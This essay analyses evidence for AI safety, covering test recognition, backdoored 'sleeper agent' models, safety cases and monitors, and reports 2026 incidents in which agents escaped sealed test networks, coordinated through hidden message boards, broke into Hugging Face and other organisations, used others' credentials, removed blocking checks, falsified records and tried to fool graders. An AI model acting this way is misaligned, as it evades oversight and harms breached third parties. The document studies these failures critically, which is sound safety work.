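Test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognize tests, and how much weaker depends on whether it recognizes them one at a time or all at once. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would seize power if it could. Suppose also that such a model, judging each test separately, would spot 90 percent of them and behave well in those, but give itself away in half of the others. Each test then has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If the model passes 100 tests, the chance that it is dangerous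 falls from 10 percent to about 0.07 percent.

Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a dangerous model can spot something all the tests share, such as the made-up company names. A hundred clean tests would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 2.2 percent, and a million more would barely change it. Developers would learn more from one very different kind of test than from repeating the old ones.

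Realism may not be enough, because the system could really win during a critical try but not during a safe test. Testers can fake such an opportunity, for example by leaving what looks like an unguarded way out of a sealed network. But the fake has to convince the system, which gets harder as systems get better at noticing fakes.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Developers might still learn from a warning shot, a real AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Christiano's 2022 post that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

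Whether such a warning comes depends on why AI systems fail. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thinks the main question is how often a misaligned system would be a schemer, one that hides its aims while it waits for an opportunity. Systems that cheat on tasks or pursue a garbled version of their instructions will tend to fail early and visibly. A competent schemer would not act until it expected to succeed, but one with poor judgment might act too soon, and that would be the most helpful warning.

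The term "warning shot" can be used loosely. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano calling AI's rapid advances in mathematics in October 2026 "an extremely alarming warning shot." Those advances were a warning about the speed of AI progress, but they gave developers no failed safety measure to examine.

Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from a real warning. In his lectures, Christiano says that when developers penalize models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a developer catches 100 instances of cheating a month, trains its next model against them, and then catches ten. The new model may be cheating a tenth as often, or it may be cheating just as often and hiding nine in ten cases. The developer can't tell which from its own monitoring if it also used that monitoring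 in training. It needs a check it didn't use in training, such as a manual audit of randomly chosen work.

In late 2026, Christiano was much more pessimistic than his 2022 reply might suggest. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling it. In his lectures, he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and called the available fixes "promising but partial."

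Christiano has not adopted Yudkowsky's position, and still treats failures in present systems as evidence about future ones. He says that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Much of his worry is about speed. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he thinks that ten years of progress could happen in one, and that risk assessment is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. If researchers need three months to study each important failure, they can study 40 in ten years but only four in one year. They may therefore learn too little from experiments that would have been enough at the slower pace.

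### Causing small failures on purpose

Researchers can produce a small version of the failure themselves instead of waiting for a warning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they searched for inputs that set off a model's hidden behavior and trained the model not to respond that way. Some models instead learned to recognize their real trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

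This is real trial and error on the safety method without the disaster. One such result is enough to show that a method can fail, but a success would prove less because Hubinger and colleagues planted the fault deliberately. A harmful aim that developed by accident might be harder or easier to remove. Researchers who rely on induced failures have to assume that the artificial fault resembles a natural one they have never seen, and would behave the same way in a much more capable system.

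Critics of NASA's simulators and NORAD's test tapes objected that people can only simulate what they have thought of, and this objection also applies to the method. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting up ordinary training conditions and seeing which faults develop, instead of planting one. They then have less control over which faults they get, but more reason to think that those faults could happen by accident.

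### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for its models' faults. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user. A fixed set of tests would probably have missed some of this, because it covers only problems the developer already knows about.

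However, the results depend on the auditors' access and computing power, and don't show how often the problems occur in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains. If the auditors find nothing, developers have to assume that the auditors could have found any problems that were there. That assumption is plausible when the auditor is stronger than the model it examines, but hardest to believe for the newest and most capable model, which has no stronger auditor.

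Outsiders can help by testing for problems that a developer doesn't check for. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. A model is less likely to have adapted to another company's tests than to its developer's own. But the two companies train their models in similar ways and read the same research, so they may overlook the same problems, much as separate teams of programmers got the same difficult inputs wrong. They also tested only models that the public could already use.

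Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers rely less on finding every fault beforehand. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would set up several safeguards to detect a misaligned model and then correct course, even if they had never solved alignment in general. They could then learn by trial and error again, because they would catch the error before it became a catastrophe.

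The plan assumes that the safeguards will still work when developers need them. Viking 1 lost its means of correction by accident, but a misaligned AI system might also have a reason to disable the means of correcting it. A developer would therefore need to test the safeguards against a system that was trying to get past them.

### Arguing for safety in writing

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British authorities required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using them for AI training runs. Their main advantage is that managers have to show that a system is safe, whereas at NASA the engineers had to show that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch.

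*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make. Each depends on something the developer has not observed.

| Argument | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests have brought out everything it can do |
| It might try, but outside controls would stop it | The controls would defeat plans that nobody has thought of |
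| It could succeed, but it would not try | Its behavior in tests will continue when it has real power |
| Trusted AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers are honest and competent where people can't check them |

The argument from inability is the easiest to support, and it doesn't require developers to know the system's aims. But it stops working as the system's abilities grow, which is when developers most need a safety case. They then have to argue from controls or from the system's character, where the evidence is weaker. Anthropic says it will maintain parallel lines of argument, which is sensible only if they don't all fail for the same reason. They could all fail together if a model recognized every test and hid both its abilities and its aims.

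A safety case can also become paperwork that records what people already believe. In 2005 engineers completed a safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod patrol aircraft. The next year a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the engineers had left about 40 percent of the hazards open. He also found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years.

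Developers writing a safety case for a training run have even less evidence than the Nimrod engineers had, because the model doesn't exist yet. They have to forecast its abilities from smaller models, which assumes that no important ability will appear for the first time in the larger one. They can check part of that forecast during training. If they predict that the model will fail a certain hacking test halfway through the run and it passes, they learn that their argument was wrong and can still stop the run. This works only if the model performs to its full ability when they test it.

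## What AI developers did with their own warnings in 2026

OpenAI had at least four chances to find out what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack was serious, but both companies could recover from it, and trial and error depends on failures of that kind. OpenAI's handling of the earlier signals and other developers' response to the attack are therefore good evidence of how well AI developers learn from incidents.

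Most of what outsiders know about the warning signs comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week it published the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, so OpenAI had reason to be careful about what it admitted. But several facts in the report embarrass OpenAI, which had no reason to invent them.

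### Two months of signals

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, because the files it needed were on the internet and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to break into an internal server that supplied agents with software. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating through the server. OpenAI seems to have missed all this at the time and reconstructed it after the attack.

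Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did about it, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board in early July. An engineer's request for clearer instructions similarly got lost inside Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident.

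On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can hack software, and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. Although the on-call staff knew much of what was happening, they advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have found it hard to see an attack as alarming when the agents' task was to attack things, much as NASA saw a foam strike as a routine repair.

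Late on July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. This time staff took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had found and told the manufacturer. They resumed hacking tests on July 7. These repairs were sensible for a faulty server, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Other employees had seen the board in May and again in June.

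The rebuilt server went into service early on July 6, but agents were using the internet again 47 hours later. They set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Most of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so the delay had probably given the model practice.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff searched the agents' files only after another alarm on July 19, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They stopped the tests on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day. Fortune (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

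OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Axios says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The June alarm may have been harder to recognize at the time, because OpenAI hasn't said how many alarms its responders handled in those months, and this one may have been one of hundreds that led nowhere. But stopping one test for a few days would have caused very little disruption, so the staff did not need strong evidence to justify it.

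### Deciding when to stop

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easy test. Staff had also received an alarm two weeks before the breach and let the agents continue. Earlier alarms would not have helped if staff had responded the same way.

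A new rule at OpenAI addresses that problem more directly. The company expects staff who receive a severe alarm to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that *Challenger*'s engineers faced, because the people who want to continue have to make the case. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the right to stop a test.

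The rule will be harder to keep if false alarms are common. Suppose OpenAI gets 40 severe alarms a month, one of them real, and staff can dismiss 30 of the false ones in time. They would then pause work ten times a month, nine of them needlessly. After a few quiet months, a manager with a deadline could easily see those pauses as waste and start weakening the rule.

OpenAI also looked for causes in its training methods and found runs in which agents had been rewarded for cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained and copied the original. In another, agents explored off-limits parts of the system more and more often as training went on. Broken tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks would take away much of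 the agents' reason to cheat, but OpenAI says that in training on this scale it is hard to make sure every task can be solved as intended.

The company attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events," namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But an agent had already persisted with an impossible task on May 8, and agents were exchanging messages within a week. Although the combination resembles the unforeseeable ones Perrow describes, it was surprising mainly to people who did not know about these earlier events.

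### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outside researchers in while its own investigation was still under way, which few companies in other industries would do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company between July 29 and August 16. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

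The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could therefore study the agents' reasoning in detail, but not the staff's. They did not examine the decision of June 27, which is probably the decision other companies could learn most from.

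OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the agreement. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Their frankness is reassuring, but it shows how much independence investigators give up when they rely on a company's invitation.

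The investigation was originally planned to last two days. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and on the third they received a much larger set. According to Cotra, they learned only on the second-to-last day how hard the agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, so they would have missed this if they had stopped on schedule.

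The two reports are hard to reconcile on that point. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the falsifications all appear to have been small tests. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from these transcripts, but readers can't check whether they do.

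The reports also differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for answers to the test. The investigators think most of them were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not remove the main reason for the attacks.

The investigators' own evidence has weaknesses too. They could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some had deliberately misled them. The investigators also could not run the experimental model behind most of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier said a full investigation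 could take weeks or months and that outsiders should be able to run the models involved. By that standard, this investigation was useful but preliminary.

### One contractor, four developers

Other developers could learn from the Hugging Face attack without being harmed themselves, and Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the company stopped all its hacking tests and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. By the next day, it had found six runs in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April.

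The search shows how much a company can miss in its own records. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so Anthropic's staff would have had only about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six if they had read 1,000 random transcripts. They needed to search everything and know what to look for. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, an Israeli security company that several developers hire to test their models. The test machines should have had no internet connection, but someone had set them up wrongly. About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta disclosed that the same problem had let one of its models break into another company. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*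 (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that models in one of Irregular's tests had reached the internet because of a setup error.

The table compares four cases for which both dates are known at least roughly.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in tests involving Irregular | From April | July 30 | A search that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
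| Google's model in Irregular's tests | May | August or September | An inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI's agents in an Australian government health data portal | June 18 | September 24 | An announcement by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | OpenAI's investigation, after Hugging Face had announced an attack |

The public learned of the last of these events first. If Google or Irregular had noticed and published the May incidents at the time, Anthropic would have had a reason to search its records two months earlier. OpenAI might also have taken the June 27 alarm more seriously if it had known that another company's model had just attacked real businesses during a test.

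Four competing developers had relied on one contractor, Irregular, so one kind of mistake could affect them all. A shared contractor can also warn every client as soon as it finds a fault in one client's test. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that human error and time pressure had caused the incidents and that the company had fixed the problem within a day. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty setup until late July, about three months after the first incident.

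Lahav had also published few technical details by then. In August he wrote an 11,000-word article about the future of AI security, but it did not explain what had gone wrong. Irregular's clients may know more, but other testing companies would have to guess which mistake to avoid.

### Configuration errors and model behavior

Lahav blames the faulty setup and says the models did not subvert any safeguards. ABC News reports that other critics of the industry also attribute many of the year's incidents to poor security. Anthropic likewise considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access and that their task was to break into a machine, so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

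On this view, the lessons are useful but ordinary. Testers should check that a sealed network is really sealed, state which targets are off limits, and read the logs while the test is running. None of this requires solving alignment. In *Scoop*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that AI security researchers also see simple fixes for some of what made the Hugging Face attack look so dangerous.

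The explanation fits Irregular's tests much better than the Hugging Face case, where the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Even in Irregular's tests, the outcome depended partly on the model. Anthropic's oldest model recognized that it had reached a real company and carried on. A newer one considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to know whether its models are improving.

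*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI field concentrates too much on components such as the model, when accidents come from how people, machines and incentives interact. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. If so, it doesn't help much to argue over whether the model or the setup caused an incident. A sealed network would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, and a model that stopped sooner would have made them much less serious. A developer that can do both should, especially since it can't be sure that either will work every time.

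Sealing the network can make tests less realistic, however. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure their hacking skills. There is a good case for this, since models can often tell when a test is artificial. But a more realistic test can also do more harm when it goes wrong. OpenAI has also disclosed an incident in one of the institute's tests, where the institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

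### From 44 incidents to tens of thousands

In May 2026, the month of OpenAI's first signals, METR published a review of risks from agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information. The Decoder reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments and some by hiding what they had done. So two months before the attack, the four developers had a shared record of the kind of behavior that led to it. METR could count only the incidents that came to its attention, so the total doesn't measure how often they happened.

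The number of known cases grew quickly once the companies searched for them. Mills reported on September 26, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most were not known to have caused harm. The total included unsuccessful attempts and tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehavior.

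Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even behavior that is rare can produce a very high count. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in an experiment where it could not otherwise complete the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, mostly repeats of the same event. American nuclear regulators also faced a very large number of events, but they could discard most of them because they had a risk model for each plant. AI developers have no comparable model for deciding which few of their cases came close to a disaster.

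OpenAI had many cases to review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the review had been slower than the company would have liked. At the end of July, a source told reporters that the other escapes OpenAI had found were limited and that none of the agents was thought to have left the company's network (Insurance Journal (2026)). By late September, the public knew that several agents had left it. Agents had taken over a German wiki to use as another message board, visited American government websites in ways OpenAI had not intended, and entered the Australian portal.

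OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (Tom's Hardware). In the wiki case, the company did not say what it had known or when. It said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior, according to a September 2026 article in Fortune. That describes the rules fairly, but a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have taken over the site.

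OpenAI's policy then began to change. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes OpenAI as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand," and reports that the company promised a framework for disclosures. On September 16, OpenAI committed to investigating and reporting misaligned behavior, and described six cases, including models that had covered up mistakes or made up data (Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026)). An increase in disclosures after such a policy change is not evidence that the agents were getting worse. Danish air traffic controllers also reported far more incidents once a new law protected them.

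### The alarm of September 20

OpenAI's new procedures were tested on September 20, when a research model in training got past the network's filters and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutoff failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

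OpenAI stopped its tests in less than three hours in September, a great improvement on July, when it took 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet. The agents in July needed about 76 hours to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, so a response as fast as September's would have stopped them days before they got in. They would have had to work about 27 times faster to get in before the tests stopped.

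The failure of the stopping mechanism is still worrying, because OpenAI had just learned in the summer how much might depend on it. A company can also find this sort of fault by pressing the button during a drill, without any agent misbehaving. The incident had one clear benefit: it revealed the fault when the agent had only contacted a chatbot.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. It also delayed releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior.

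### What the pauses achieved

Wildavsky would probably have liked much about these events. Society had encountered a new danger on a fairly small scale, and companies responded by stopping dangerous tests, watching their agents more closely and giving outsiders access. Anthropic arranged for METR to review its incidents as well. A machine-written summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), adds that the company temporarily halted training and changed its organization. By contrast, after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA kept the planes flying while they worked on a fix.

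Each repair tended to address only the latest route agents had used. In early July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses that agents had just exploited, and the agents found others within two days. It later planned to put several independent barriers around each test, so that one unknown flaw would not be enough for an agent to escape. But in September an agent found another way out. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe. Other executives and researchers doubt that anyone can list in advance all the ways a resourceful agent might get around its limits.

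*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) argues that there is a deeper problem in the companies themselves. It compares AI developers with the organizations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identifies four causes of drift toward failure: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, internal divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and weak independent oversight. According to the paper, all four are already present in AI companies, and a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift.

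OpenAI's own account is strong evidence of poor communication within the company. Employees saw the message board in May and June, but the leaders who needed to know about it in July did not know. The terms of the outside investigation are some evidence of weak oversight, and Lahav's remark about time pressure is some evidence of pressure to produce. There is less evidence of false confidence from past success, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff let the June test continue because earlier tests had ended safely.

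Barkett and colleagues accept that their three historical cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, which limits the comparison as a forecast. A company that pauses its most advanced training and holds back a new model also doesn't look much like NASA in 1986, where delay was unacceptable without clear data. Their proposals are useful even if the diagnosis is only partly right. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, written answers to every safety objection, and an independent investigator like the one that studies American air crashes. Such an investigator could have asked the on-call staff why they let the test continue on June 27.

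Cotra calls the attack she investigated a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one developers get. The agents described their plans openly in their reasoning and were trying to deceive an automatic scoring program, but agents that set out to deceive people could hide what they were doing much better. Companies could also play down what they found. In late August, she expected that within about six months the most advanced agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

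The incidents disclosed since then don't refute her, because they were much smaller or had happened before she wrote. A year with few incidents wouldn't refute her either, since it could mean that agents had become safer or that they had become better at hiding. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets on July 19, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

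Developers can at least estimate how much their monitors miss. Suppose staff secretly plant 100 misbehaving runs in a month of normal work, and the monitors catch 80 of them along with 20 real cases. If real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 25 real cases, and the monitors missed five. But staff can plant only misbehavior they can imagine, and if real agents hide better than the planted ones, the true number is higher than 25. OpenAI says it is adding similar automatic checks to find out whether its controls work.
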